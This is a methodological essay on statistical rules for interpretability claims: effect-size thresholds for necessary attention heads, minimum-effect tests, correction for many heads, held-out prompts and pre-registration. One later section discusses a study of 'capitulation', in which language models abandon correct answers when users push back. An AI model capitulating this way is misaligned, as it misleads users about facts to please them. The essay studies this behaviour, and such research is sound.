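In the 144-head example, removing the component has to cause a drop of more than 0.3 logits, and removing the random one a drop of less than 0.15. A related rule in *Criterion E4* requires a component to account for at least 10% of the logit difference before it is included in a claim about the main mechanism. Anything below 5% counts as a minor contributor. The page gives the example of a head that is called a core member of a circuit although it contributes 3% and another head contributes 60%.

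These are sensible rules of thumb, but the evidence for the exact numbers is weak. The necessity page lists only two numerical calibration points, both for the name mover heads of Wang and colleagues. The score is about 0.87 under mean ablation, where the logit difference supposedly falls from 3.56 to 0.46, and below 0.50 under resample ablation. But Wang and colleagues reported a loss of only 5% when they knocked out all three name movers. The 0.87 is probably a sufficiency score mislabeled as necessity, since the page also gives 0.87 as the fraction of the logit difference that the whole circuit recovers on its own, and the remaining 13% of 3.56 is 0.46. With the published loss of 5%, the framework's best-known example would count as "not necessary".

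The calibration points for *Criterion E4* are recoveries of 87%, 89.5% and 93% by entire circuits, which don't show where to set the minimum for one head. The framework's pages also differ on the rule. Mechanistic Validity's *External Validity* page judges effect magnitude by whether the circuit recovers at least 70% of the behaviour and whether the effect is at least one standard deviation above the average for random ablations of the same size. For the ordinary heads described above, one standard deviation above their average is 0.06 logits, a fifth of the minimum under the 10% rule. Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion I1* page gives no numerical minimum for necessity, although it calls for at least 30 to 50 prompts.

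An example in Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 2* counts a circuit as necessary because ablating it reduces the logit difference by 0.73, compared with 0.12 for a random set, but the units are unclear. If these are fractions, the random set's effect exceeds the 0.05 limit. If they are logits, they conflict with the absolute effect of 2.1 logits in the same example.

The framework also describes scores below 0.10 as indistinguishable from those of random components, which isn't true in general. The head with a drop of 0.2 logits (7% of the margin) on 100 prompts would be easy to distinguish from controls that do nothing.

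A convention makes studies easier to compare and prevents researchers from choosing a minimum to suit their results. For now, a team that uses 10% should defend it as a reasonable definition of a material loss, rather than cite the framework as evidence that smaller effects don't matter.

### Is any cut-off arbitrary?

Critics of cut-offs can object that a head with an estimated drop of 0.31 logits passes and one with 0.29 fails, although nothing important happens at 0.3. The exact boundary can also affect the results, as it did in Yavuz's study. After review, Yavuz changed the definition of a flip from a loss of at least the clean margin to a loss greater than it, because rounding often produced exact ties. For one model, that reduced the number of questions with two separate flipping subsets from four to three.

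Statisticians have had the same argument about p-values. Patra and Jha describe proposals to lower the usual cut-off to 0.005, to justify it case by case, and to stop dividing results into significant and non-significant. They conclude that a justified threshold can be suitable for decisions, but that crossing it should not be equated with scientific importance. Whether to call a head "necessary" is such a decision, because researchers either use the word or don't. Researchers who set no minimum still have one in effect, because the number of prompts then determines the smallest effect that counts.

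Mechanistic Validity's *Dependency Order* goes further, holding that a claim has no definite meaning until researchers state a numerical threshold that would disprove it. This is too strong, since "removing this head lowers the margin" is definite enough without one. The view is more persuasive for an ambiguous word like "necessary". Mechanistic Validity also defends its tiers by arguing that a continuous score would suggest too much precision. But its tiers separate claims with different kinds of evidence, so the argument does not justify treating effects of 0.31 and 0.29 logits differently.

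It is better to derive the minimum from the claim the team hopes to make. To claim that the model usually picks the wrong name without the head, the team needs a minimum of about 3 logits. To claim that accuracy falls by at least 10 points, it needs 1.26 logits, given the assumptions above. To claim that the head accounts for at least a tenth of the margin, it needs 0.3 logits. Readers may still disagree about which loss is material, but they can see what the team meant and check whether the number fits.

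The cliff matters less if the team reports the estimate and its confidence interval whatever the verdict. With a standard error of 0.05 logits, the 95% intervals for the two heads run from 0.21 to 0.41 and from 0.19 to 0.39, so readers can easily see that the heads hardly differ. Patra and Jha describe a measure that summarises such an interval, the second-generation p-value. Despite its name, it is the fraction of the interval that lies within the range of negligible effects, with an adjustment for very wide intervals. If effects between −0.3 and 0.3 logits are negligible, it is 0.45 for the head with the drop of 0.31 and 0.55 for the other. Both results are inconclusive about whether the effect is large enough.

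The team can also show how the verdict changes with the minimum. In an invented set of results, these numbers of heads pass the corrected test and reach each minimum:

| Minimum drop (logits) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads that pass | 11 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

The count hardly changes between 0.2 and 0.5 logits, so a minimum of 0.25 or 0.4 would have given nearly the same result. If the count had fallen from 11 to 2 over that range, the number of "necessary" heads would mostly reflect the choice of minimum. Such a table is a check on the main result, and the team still has to name the minimum that decides the claim before seeing the data, so that it can't pick whichever column suits it.

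## How should the minimum effect size and the corrected test be combined?

If a team sets the minimum at 0.3 logits, the two-part rule requires the drop to be significantly greater than zero and the estimated drop to be at least 0.3. A minimum-effect test requires the drop to be significantly greater than 0.3. The two-part rule misses fewer important heads, but it also passes many heads whose true effects are slightly below the minimum.

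### The same heads under both rules

For a head with average drop D and standard error SE, the two calculations are:

- Two-part rule: compute z = D/SE, check that its p-value is significant after correction, and check that D is at least 0.3.
- Minimum-effect test: compute z = (D − 0.3)/SE and check that its p-value is significant after correction.

The minimum-effect test is equivalent to requiring the lower confidence bound to exceed the minimum. At the Bonferroni cut-off of z = 3.39, a head passes if D − 3.39 × SE is above 0.3. With 100 prompts, the standard error is 0.05 logits, so the estimate must exceed 0.3 + 3.39 × 0.05, or about 0.47 logits. A separate test against zero is unnecessary, because a lower bound above 0.3 is also above zero.

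The table shows how often a head would pass with 100 prompts.

| True average drop (logits) | Passes the two-part rule | Passes the minimum-effect test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2% | almost never |
| 0.3 | 50% | 0.03% |
| 0.35 | 84% | 0.8% |
| 0.4 | 98% | 8% |
| 0.5 | almost always | 73% |
| 0.6 | almost always | 99.5% |

In the two-part column, the test against zero makes no difference. Roychoudhury, Scheuer and Neuenschwander (2019), in *Beyond p-values*, give a formula for the sample size at which any estimate that reaches the minimum is automatically significant. In the notation used here it is

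n = (z × s / minimum)²,

where s is the standard deviation across prompts. With a z of 3.39 this comes to 32 prompts. Beyond that number, the two-part rule amounts to checking whether the estimate is at least 0.3, and it makes no difference whether the team tested one head or 144.

Comparing the estimated drop directly with the 0.3-logit minimum is harmless for heads with no effect. With 100 prompts, such a head would need an estimate six standard errors above zero to pass, which is very unlikely even in 144 attempts. But heads just below the minimum can easily pass. If ten heads each have a true drop of 0.25 logits and their estimates err independently, at least one passes with 82% probability. The Bonferroni-corrected minimum-effect test keeps the chance of passing any head with a true drop of 0.3 or less to at most 5%, whatever the true effects are.

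### Screening heads and making claims about them

Roychoudhury and colleagues designed their version of the two-part rule for early drug trials, in which a company has to decide whether to continue developing a drug. They require a significant p-value and an estimate that reaches a "decision value" chosen with clinicians. In a lung cancer trial, the one-sided p-value had to be below 0.1 and the estimated hazard ratio had to be 0.70 or lower, meaning that the rate of disease progression or death was at most 70% of the rate under standard care. With 70 progressions or deaths, the chance of continuing was 3% for a drug with no effect, 74% for a true hazard ratio of 0.6 and 92% for a ratio of 0.5.

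If the true effect equals the decision value, the chance of passing is about 50% however large the trial is. Roychoudhury and colleagues consider this desirable because drugs better than this value should usually go forward and worse ones should not. They also treat a trial that meets only one of the two criteria as inconclusive, not as a failure.

Their argument works because another trial follows. An interpretability team is in the same position if it wants a shortlist of heads to study further, since a head that passes by luck wastes only some computing time. The two-part rule is also defensible if the paper claims only that the estimated drop was at least 0.3 logits and gives the interval. If the paper claims that the true drop from removing the head is more than 0.3 logits, the team needs the minimum-effect test.

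*A Proposed Hybrid Effect Size Plus p-Value Criterion* (Dreher, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2021) compared rules of both kinds in 100,000 simulated studies, to check an earlier simulation by Goodman and colleagues, who proposed the two-part rule in 2019. In the table, a false positive means declaring an effect when the true effect is no larger than the minimum, and a false negative means missing an effect larger than the minimum.

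| Requirement | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| p below 0.05 against zero | 41.4% | 22.1% |
| p below 0.005 against zero | 27.0% | 36.7% |
| Estimate reaches the minimum | 19.2% | 10.9% |
| p below 0.05 and estimate reaches the minimum | 11.6% | 25.0% |
| Whole 95% interval beyond the minimum | 0.6% | 52.5% |

Making the test against zero ten times stricter still left a false positive rate of 27%, more than twice that of the two-part rule. These rates depend on the mix of studies in the simulation, which had between 5 and 100 observations each and true effects spread evenly over a wide range. The simulation also didn't correct for multiple tests, and doing so would make the interval rule miss even more effects.

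Dreher and colleagues also propose a compromise test, which averages over the possible negligible effects instead of guarding against the largest one. It had 4.9% false positives and 34.2% false negatives. But the test used the true distribution of negligible effects, which a research team would have to guess.

They also found that more powerful studies do not reliably reduce the share of the two-part rule's positive results that are false. A similar problem arises in genetics, where researchers often test thousands of genes at once. *From reads to genes to pathways*, a guide to gene-activity analysis, warns that combining a false discovery rate cut-off with an effect size cut-off does not control the false discovery rate correctly. *edgeR v4* also warns against choosing genes by one criterion and then sorting or filtering them by the other. Both recommend testing whether the effect exceeds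 the minimum.

### How many prompts the minimum-effect test needs

Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size. To find the number of prompts for a given power, let m be the minimum, δ the true drop, and z₁ the corrected cut-off. A head passes if its estimate is above

m + z₁ × s/√n.

For 80% power, this bar has to be 0.84 standard errors below the true drop, because a normally distributed estimate falls above that point 80% of the time. Setting m + z₁ × s/√n equal to δ − 0.84 × s/√n and solving for n gives

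n = [(z₁ + 0.84) × s / (δ − m)]².

For a true drop of 0.5 logits, that is [(3.39 + 0.84) × 0.5/0.2]², or about 112 prompts. If the team had tested only one head, 39 would have been enough. The distance between the true drop and the minimum matters much more than the number of heads:

| True drop (logits) | Distance above the minimum | Prompts for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 112 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 448 |
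| 0.35 | 0.05 | about 1,800 |
| 0.31 | 0.01 | about 44,800 |

A team cannot plan for 80% power for an effect equal to the minimum, because the sample-size formula would divide by zero. It has to plan for a larger effect that it would be unwilling to miss. If the true effect is smaller than that, a failed test will often mean only that the team used too few prompts.

### An evaluation that calculated its own power

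The difference between detecting an effect and passing a combined rule affected the results of *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026). Zhou compared language models without ablating them. The models' text was about equally toxic on average and in its worst tenth, and the study examined whether extreme toxicity became rarer at different rates, as measured by the tail index. Zhou would report a difference between two models only if the 95% intervals for their tail indices did not overlap and the estimates differed by more than 0.10.

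To plan the study, Zhou used the standard sample-size formula for a test against zero. For 80% power to detect a difference of 0.10, it gave 1,570 extreme scores per model, which requires about 30,000 prompts. Zhou then generated artificial data with known differences, 80 pairs of samples at a time, and counted how often the combined rule passed:

| True difference | Share of pairs that passed |
|---|---|
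| 0 | at most 4% |
| 0.05 | at most 9% |
| 0.10 | levels off at about 46% |
| 0.15 | 79% with 1,000 extreme scores, 90% with 1,500 |
| 0.20 | 94% with 1,000 extreme scores |

With the planned sample, the rule therefore reached 80% power only when the true effect was about one and a half times the minimum. The two criteria were nearly the same because each interval extends about 0.05 on either side of its estimate, so two intervals stop overlapping when the estimates differ by about 0.10, which is the minimum. With more data the intervals narrow and only the minimum matters, so the pass rate for a true effect of 0.10 stays near one half.

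Only one of the six pairs of real models was similar enough in average and worst-case toxicity to be compared. Its tail indices differed by 0.095 and the intervals overlapped, so it failed both criteria. Zhou calls this result stronger than an ordinary non-significant one because the sample size was planned around the smallest difference worth publishing. This claim is hard to accept because the rule misses a true difference of that size more than half the time. However, Zhou recommends reading the result as "no effect detected" in this pair, not as proof that there is none.

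A minimum effect size is not enough without an interval or a test. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, Zhou compared a model with a copy whose inputs contained added noise, and the tail indices differed by 0.28, nearly three times the minimum. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. The combined rule would have rejected the pilot result because the intervals overlapped widely.

### Effects that no rule can classify

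Some heads are too close to the minimum for any statistical method to classify reliably. Hait (2026), in *When Is a Relevance Threshold Statistically Resolvable?*, calculates how close is too close. The answer depends on the minimum measured in standard errors,

λ = minimum / SE,

which is 0.3/0.05 = 6 with 100 prompts. Suppose the team only has to distinguish effects at least a fraction ε below the minimum from effects at least a fraction ε above it, and can ignore those in between. Every method has a worst-case chance of passing a head that is too weak and a worst-case chance of missing one that is strong enough. Hait proves that in large samples the sum of these two chances cannot be lower than

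2 × [1 − Φ(ελ)],

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. A sum of 1 is no better than ignoring the data and always giving the same answer. With 100 prompts, the lower bounds are:

| Too weak (logits) | Strong enough (logits) | Smallest possible sum of the two error rates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27 or less | 0.33 or more | 0.55 |
| 0.24 or less | 0.36 or more | 0.23 |
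| 0.15 or less | 0.45 or more | 0.003 |

The team would need about 750 prompts to distinguish 0.27 from 0.33 with a 5% error rate on each side, and about 75,000 to distinguish 0.297 from 0.303 at the same error rate.

Hait distinguishes three cases. If λ grows without limit as data accumulate, as it does with a fixed minimum such as 0.3 logits, a method can eventually classify every effect that is not too close to the minimum. If λ shrinks to zero, important and negligible effects become indistinguishable. If λ settles at a finite value above zero, errors never disappear. This last case includes a minimum of three standard errors, one of the noise-based rules in the previous section, because its λ is always 3. Even for effects 50% above and below that minimum, the two error rates sum to at least 0.13, however many prompts are used.

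The proof also shows that, when λ is large, checking only whether the estimate exceeds the minimum gives the smallest sum of the two errors. With 100 prompts, the two-part rule does exactly this. For true drops of 0.27 and 0.33 logits, its errors add up to 0.55, the lowest possible sum. The errors of the corrected minimum-effect test add up to 0.997, because it almost never passes a head with a drop of 0.27 but misses one with a drop of 0.33 more than 99% of the time. The corrected test is therefore a poor way to sort heads into two groups, and a team should use it only if a false claim of necessity would be much worse than a missed one.

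Hait also calculates the share of significant effects that are smaller than the minimum. In one illustration, the true effects are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.3, and effects smaller than 0.2 in either direction are negligible. The share of significant results that are negligible falls to about 15% with 37 observations, then rises towards 50% as the sample grows and the test detects nearly every effect. Testing against zero was therefore most useful for finding important effects at a moderate sample size. These results assume independent observations and a minimum chosen without looking at the data.

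### Correcting minimum-effect p-values

Bonferroni and Holm work the same way for minimum-effect tests as for tests against zero. The team calculates a p-value for each head using the minimum in place of zero, then applies the correction to all 144. *Topconfects*, a paper on ranking genes by effect size, gives the formula for TREAT, a widely used minimum-effect test in genetics:

p = 1 − F((|x| − e)/s) + 1 − F((|x| + e)/s).

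Here x is the estimated effect, s is its standard error, e is the minimum effect size, and F is the cumulative distribution function of the t distribution. The second half of the formula covers effects in the opposite direction. A necessity claim is only about drops, so it needs only the first half, with x in place of |x|.

The null hypothesis covers every drop up to 0.3 logits, but the formula uses a single value. *Statistical analysis of differential gene expression relative to a fold change threshold* explains that this is the value hardest to reject. For a head whose estimate is above 0.3, that value is 0.3. If the true drop is smaller than 0.3, a false positive is even less likely.

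Suppose four heads have the following estimates on 100 prompts, and none of the other 140 exceeds 0.3 logits:

| Estimated drop (logits) | z against 0.3 | p | Holm cut-off | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 6.4 | 8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.05/144 = 0.000347 | yes |
| 0.49 | 3.8 | 0.00007 | 0.05/143 = 0.000350 | yes |
| 0.46 | 3.2 | 0.0007 | 0.05/142 = 0.000352 | no |
| 0.40 | 2.0 | 0.023 | not reached | no |

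All four pass the two-part rule. Holm gives the same result as Bonferroni here, because its cut-off hardly rises until many heads have passed. Benjamini-Hochberg would also accept the head with a drop of 0.46, since its p-value of 0.0007 is below 3 × 0.05/144. It would control the expected share of accepted heads whose true drop is 0.3 or less, provided its assumptions about dependence hold.

### Too few random controls

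The number of controls limits how small a p-value can be, as with the 500 random ablations in *Refit the Probe*. Even 1,000 controls are too few for 144 tests. A head that does more damage than any control has a p-value of 1/1,001, which Bonferroni correction raises to 0.14, whether its effect is 0.5 logits or 50.

Holm does not help, because its first cut-off is the same as Bonferroni's. Benjamini-Hochberg can help if at least three heads beat every control, since the third-smallest p-value only has to be below 0.00104.

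The simplest solution is to run more controls. The minimum is 2,879, and with that many, a head fails the corrected test if even one control matches its effect. With 10,000 controls, a head can still pass if up to two match it, and with 30,000, up to nine can. Running 2,879 controls for each of 144 heads on 100 prompts would take about 41 million runs of the model. Another solution is to fit a normal curve to the 1,000 control effects and read a smaller p-value from its tail, but the result depends on the shape of the tail beyond the range of effects the team observed. It is usually better to test fewer heads.

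More controls cannot replace more prompts, because controls only compare the head with other disturbances on the chosen prompts. They don't measure how much the result might change with different prompts.

### Why the largest estimates are too large

Suppose 20 heads each have a true drop of 0.25 logits, which is below the minimum. If each estimate from 100 prompts has a standard error of 0.05 and the errors are independent, the largest of the 20 estimates will be about 0.34 on average, which is above the minimum. A team that reports the head with the largest estimate would then typically report a drop that is too large.

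Estimates that pass a stricter test overstate the true effect more. Heads with a true drop of 0.4 logits almost always pass the two-part rule, so their passing estimates average about 0.4. Only 8% of these heads pass the corrected minimum-effect test, and their estimates average 0.49. These heads do exceed the minimum, but their estimates are nearly a quarter too high on average.

Patra and Jha point out that a 95% interval loses its stated coverage if researchers report it only because it excluded zero. They cite an analysis of 23,551 randomised medical trials, which estimated that effects are exaggerated on average when p-values are in the range most often reported as significant. The trials' 95% intervals contained the true effect only about 90% of the time.

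The team can avoid exaggerating the effects by choosing heads on one set of prompts and estimating their effects on a held-out set. The luck that helped a head get selected does not carry over to the held-out prompts, so the new estimate is correct on average. The held-out prompts need new templates, because near-copies of the selection prompts would share some of the same errors. The team also has to report the held-out estimate for every selected head, since reporting only those that pass would bring the exaggeration back.

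Testing fewer heads also reduces the correction. If the team carries five heads forward, it corrects for only five tests, because it chose the heads before looking at the new data. The Bonferroni cut-off for z falls from 3.39 to 2.33, and the estimate a head needs on 100 held-out prompts falls from 0.47 to about 0.42 logits. For 80% power at a true drop of 0.5, 63 held-out prompts are enough. A thousand random controls are also enough, since 1/1,001 is well below 0.05/5. However, the team cannot make a claim about a head that missed the shortlist.

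### Certifying an effect while the data come in

The calculations so far assume that the team chooses the number of prompts in advance and analyses the results once. But researchers often look at results as they arrive and stop when the results seem clear. In a simulation by Patra and Jha, testing at each of 100 looks and stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 gave false positives in 37.6% of studies with no true effect.

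Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, offers a way to check as often as one likes. The researcher first states which prompts and interventions the claim covers, and chooses a score between 0 and 1. For activation patching, the score on each prompt pair is

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted),

where each term is a logit difference. Asiaee sets scores below 0 to 0 and scores above 1 to 1. A score of 1 means that restoring the chosen heads in the corrupted run brings back all of the clean behaviour.

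The method then calculates a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with a new one after every run. The probability that all of them contain the true average is at least 95%, so the researcher can stop at any point. To certify that the average is at least 0.90, the researcher continues until the lower bound reaches 0.90 or the computing budget runs out. This is a minimum-effect test that allows the researcher to check the results repeatedly. For a scan of K components, Asiaee suggests dividing the permitted error rate by K, as in Bonferroni correction.

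Asiaee compares two ways of building the intervals. Hoeffding intervals depend only on the number of runs and the range of the score, so they are simple but wide. Betting intervals are narrower when the scores vary little. For each possible average, the method tracks the capital of an imaginary gambler who bets against that average. If the average is correct, the game is fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the starting capital by 20. The interval excludes any average for which the gambler reaches that multiple.

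The main experiment tested five circuits of 3 to 13 heads in GPT-2 small on the task of picking the right name. Their estimated recovery was between 0.959 and 0.972. Betting intervals certified all five circuits at 0.90 after 102 to 118 prompt pairs and at 0.95 after 357 to 1,545. Hoeffding intervals took nearly 2,000 pairs to certify three circuits at 0.90 and did not certify the other two within the limit of 2,000.

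In another experiment, Asiaee tested whether smaller versions of an image classifier reacted like the original when some of their internal units received values from another image. Several versions were certified as agreeing with the original at least 90% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but none of the 12 main versions was certified when that chance was 50%. In 500 simulated evaluations with a check after every 10 samples, the 95% betting intervals at the stopping point still contained the true value 96.6% of the time.

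The language-model experiment certifies recovery, which is evidence of sufficiency. It certified even the circuit of three name-mover heads at 0.90, although Wang and colleagues had found that knocking out all three lowered the logit difference by only 5%. A team could use the same method for necessity by scoring the fraction of the margin lost under ablation, but it should not set negative scores to 0. If a head's drops average 0.2 logits with a standard deviation of 0.5, counting every negative drop as zero raises the average to 0.315 logits, so the head reaches the minimum of 0.3 even though its actual average is below it. Asiaee considers such clipping often acceptable, and it matters less for scores near 1 than for the small effects of single heads.

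A safer score would map drops between −6 and 6 logits onto the range from 0 to 1, so that clipping is rare. But with this wider range, Hoeffding intervals require many more prompts. Even with a sample size fixed in advance, the team would need about 14,300 prompts to show that a head's drop exceeds 0.3 logits when the estimate is 0.5, after correction for 144 tests. Betting intervals should need far fewer, though Asiaee did not test them on this problem.

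Shim (2025), in *Sequential Test for Practical Significance*, proposes another minimum-effect test that researchers can monitor continuously. Its null hypothesis is that the effect lies within a negligible range around zero. Shim also warns that stopping early tends to exaggerate the estimated effect. A team that stops as soon as a head passes should therefore measure the effect again on new prompts before reporting its size.

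### The rule in a study plan

For the 144-head example, the best choice is a minimum-effect test on held-out prompts. The plan below also applies the minimum to the damage beyond what matched controls cause, so each head has to pass two tests. Requiring both needs no correction beyond the one for the number of heads, because a second requirement can only make a false claim less likely.

If the drop beyond the controls also has a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, the plan has at least 80% power for a selected head whose true drop beyond the controls is 0.46 logits, and about 95% power for one whose true drop is 0.5 logits. These figures hold only if the head also clearly outranks the random controls.

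1. **Claim.** A head is necessary for picking the right name if mean ablation lowers the logit difference by more than 0.3 logits beyond the average effect of random disturbances of the same size. The minimum is a tenth of the clean margin of 3 logits.
2. **Selection.** Ablate all 144 heads on 100 prompts, each from a different template. Select the five heads with the largest average drops. Do not use these estimates as evidence for the claim.
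3. **Held-out measurement.** Write 100 new prompts from 100 new templates. On these prompts, ablate each selected head and run 1,000 random disturbances at the same layer, matched to the ablation in size on every prompt.
4. **Effect size.** On each prompt, subtract the average drop under the 1,000 controls from the drop under ablation. Average the differences over the 100 prompts.
5. **Test against the minimum.** Calculate a one-sided t-test of the null hypothesis that the true average difference is 0.3 logits or less.
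6. **Test against the controls.** Count the controls whose average drop is at least as large as the head's, add 1 and divide by 1,001.
7. **Correction.** Take the larger of each head's two p-values and apply Holm to the five results at the 0.05 level. The first head needs a p-value of 0.01 or less, which means an average difference of about 0.42 logits and no more than nine controls that do as much damage.
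8. **Stopping.** Analyse the held-out data once, after all 100 prompts. Do not add prompts afterwards.
9. **Verdict.** Call a head necessary, under mean ablation and on prompts of this kind, only if it passes step 7. Describe any other selected head as "not shown to be necessary".
10. **Reporting.** Give the held-out estimate and 95% interval for all five heads, whether or not they pass, and the share of prompts on which each head's drop exceeds the control average by at least 0.3 logits.

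## What makes a minimum effect size pre-specified, and what happened in studies that set one?

The 0.3-logit minimum in the plan above is useful only if the team can't change it after seeing the results. Suppose the researchers had never written it down, and removing a head lowered the margin by an average of 0.26 logits on 100 prompts. They could decide that a twelfth of the margin, 0.25 logits, is a material loss. Or they could keep 0.3 and discard ten "unusual" prompts on which removing the head raised the margin by an average of 0.2 logits, which would bring the average drop on the other 90 to 0.31. Either decision can seem reasonable to people who already know the result, and readers would learn only that the head passed.

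A minimum effect size is pre-specified if researchers fix it in a dated record before they see the data that it will judge.

### What the plan has to fix

Freezing the number is not enough, because other choices can push an estimate over it.

| Item | Possible entry for the 144-head example | What the team could do if the plan left it open |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | drop in the logit difference at the last token, under mean ablation | switch to accuracy if the drop in logits is too small |
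| Minimum | 0.3 logits beyond the matched controls | lower it to 0.25 |
| Family of tests | the five selected heads | correct only for the heads that look promising |
| Exclusions | drop a prompt only if a name in it has more than one token | drop prompts on which the ablation helped |
| Verdicts | the exact condition for "necessary", "not shown to be necessary" and "unscoreable" | call a failure "partial support" |

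Exclusions should depend only on facts that the ablation can't affect, such as how the names split into tokens. The plan also needs wording for results the team doesn't want. For *Explanation Multiplicity*, a study of how much circuit findings depend on analysis choices, Mahale (2026) drafted two abstracts in advance, one for each possible outcome.

Freezing the analysis code removes ambiguities that a written plan can leave. In *Natural Ungrokking*, a study of how small language models lose rules they had learned, Li and Sreedhar (2026) committed their scoring programs before reading the results. For one set of experiments, they also wrote a second program from the text of the plan alone. The two programs had to give the same verdicts on artificial data before either could score real data.

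### How to date it

A public registry such as the Open Science Framework stores a copy of the plan and dates it. Machine learning researchers more often use git, the version-control system where they already keep their code. They save the plan in a commit, which is a snapshot of their files, and tag the commit with a readable label. Git identifies each commit by a hash, a string calculated from its contents, so changing even one character of the plan changes the hash.

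The date on a private git commit is weak evidence of when a plan was written, because git takes it from the researcher's own computer and lets the researcher change it. Researchers can also rewrite a private history or move a tag. Even if every date is accurate, a team could write three plans, with minimums of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 logits, and later release the one that suits the results. Publishing the commit before the experiment prevents most of this, since other people can then keep copies. A team that wants to keep its plan secret can publish only the hash before the experiment and release the file later, but a hash kept private doesn't show when the plan was written.

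An archive's date does not always show that a plan came before the results. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (Richards, 2026), a study of the geometry around sparse autoencoder features, has a public archive with a permanent identifier and file hashes. Because that archive contains both the plan and the results, readers have to check the commit history to see which came first.

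A timestamp doesn't prove that the researchers hadn't already seen the data. The risk is greater here than in clinical trials, which involve many people and can take years, because one person can ablate every head of a small open model in an afternoon and then register a plan that fits the results. Testing on prompts that an outside group writes after the plan's date would be better protection. Li and Sreedhar set aside 18 training runs with new random seeds, which they say nobody has evaluated, and plan to score their replication predictions on them once. This is a good precaution, but readers still have to trust that nobody has already evaluated those runs.

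### Pilots, amendments and late thresholds

A pilot can show that a planned minimum is unrealistic, as Yavuz's did, but the pilot data shouldn't count towards the claim. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) studied cases where a language model writes one wrong plus or minus sign in otherwise correct mathematics. They used 1,000 cases to choose the layers, the direction to remove and the pass marks. After freezing these choices in git, they scored 2,253 new cases. Of 29 checks, 23 passed, and they report the six that failed. Subtracting the direction corrected 13 of 14 new errors of one kind in Llama-3.3-70B but almost none in Phi-4.

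Plans also contain mistakes, and correcting one is legitimate if the correction comes before the data it affects. Richards found that the variance estimate used to plan the sample size came from the wrong site in the model. Richards re-estimated the variance on reserved pilot data and froze the design again before measuring the main sample. Li and Sreedhar added an experiment after reading their main results, but they dated the amendment and fixed the experiment's predictions before running it. Mahale's log records the date of each change and whether Mahale had already seen the affected result.

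Some amendments need more scrutiny. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, list six deviations from their plan. One lowered a pass mark for numerical agreement from 0.99 to 0.97 before data collection, which made no difference because the measured value was 1.0000. In another, a check that was supposed to block the study failed, and they replaced the requirement to pass it with a rule that both sides of any causal comparison must use the same software. This rule deals with the problem the check had exposed.

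A paper can declare a threshold without having fixed it in advance. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested whether 25 language models that grade other models' answers change their verdicts when the same instruction is reworded. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, and on two the loss exceeded "the threshold we declare for a practically meaningful effect". By then they had seen results from a discarded pilot and from an earlier version of the benchmark, which they withdrew after review. The threshold could still be a fair test of the new data if they chose it before running the rebuilt benchmark, but if they chose it afterwards, it would only describe results they already knew. "Declare" could mean either, so a paper should report when the threshold was chosen as well as its value.

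### Directions that were significant but too weak

Aamir and Bin Adil's study shows what a fixed minimum can add to a significance test. They examined capitulation, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user objects. Eight models answered trivia questions from a pool of 568. The user then pushed back in four ways, such as expressing doubt or citing an expert.

The researchers used questions on which a model switched to a wrong answer after some objections but kept its answer after others. For each question, they subtracted the model's average activation when it kept its answer from its average when it switched. They averaged these differences over questions to get a candidate "capitulation direction". To test it, they left out one question at a time, recalculated the direction from the others and scored the left-out cases by how strongly their activations pointed along it.

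They summarised the scores as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen switch scores higher than a randomly chosen refusal to switch. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. The pre-registered gate required an AUROC of at least 0.70 that also exceeded a permutation threshold. To get that threshold, the researchers shuffled the outcomes within each question 20 times and took the mean of the resulting AUROCs plus two standard deviations.

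| Model | AUROC | Permutation threshold | Gate | Change in switches after ablation, percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.678 | 0.686 | fails both parts | not run |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 0.580 | fails the minimum | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.617 | 0.572 | fails the minimum | not run |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 0.574 | passes | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |
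| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.720 | 0.618 | passes | deferred |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.569 | 0.559 | fails the minimum | not run |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.655 | 0.603 | fails the minimum | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 0.602 | passes | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |

Four models, Qwen 1.5B and 3B and Llama 1B and 3B, beat the permutation threshold but still failed the gate. With the significance test alone, the researchers would have reported a capitulation direction in seven of the eight models instead of three. In Llama-3.2-1B, the direction that passed the significance test ranks a switch above a refusal only 57% of the time. The test was also lenient because each AUROC comes from the model's best layer, with no correction for choosing among layers.

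The plan required an ablation for every direction that passed. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing the direction at every layer lowered the share of correct answers that the model abandoned on held-out questions from 17.8% to 13.0%. This is a relative reduction of about 27%, so most of the switching remained. The same ablation did not reduce switching in Llama-3.1-8B. Aamir and Bin Adil deferred the ablation of Qwen2.5-14B because of a spending limit in the plan. They predict that it would have no effect, because the direction's AUROC in that model only just passed. The plan allowed the deferral, but that run would have been the next test of their explanation.

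They conclude, on thin evidence, that the quality of a direction rather than its statistical significance predicts whether removing it changes behaviour. They say that ablating the Qwen2.5-1.5B direction "does nothing", but its interval includes a drop of 4.8 points, the same as the estimate for the 7B model. The two models' effects differ by 2.7 points with a standard error of about 2.7, so the data hardly distinguish them. The result for Llama-3.1-8B is more informative because its interval excludes a drop that large. However, Llama-3.1-8B met the frozen minimum AUROC of 0.70, so the explanation depends on the difference between AUROCs of 0.710 and 0.778 rather than on that minimum.

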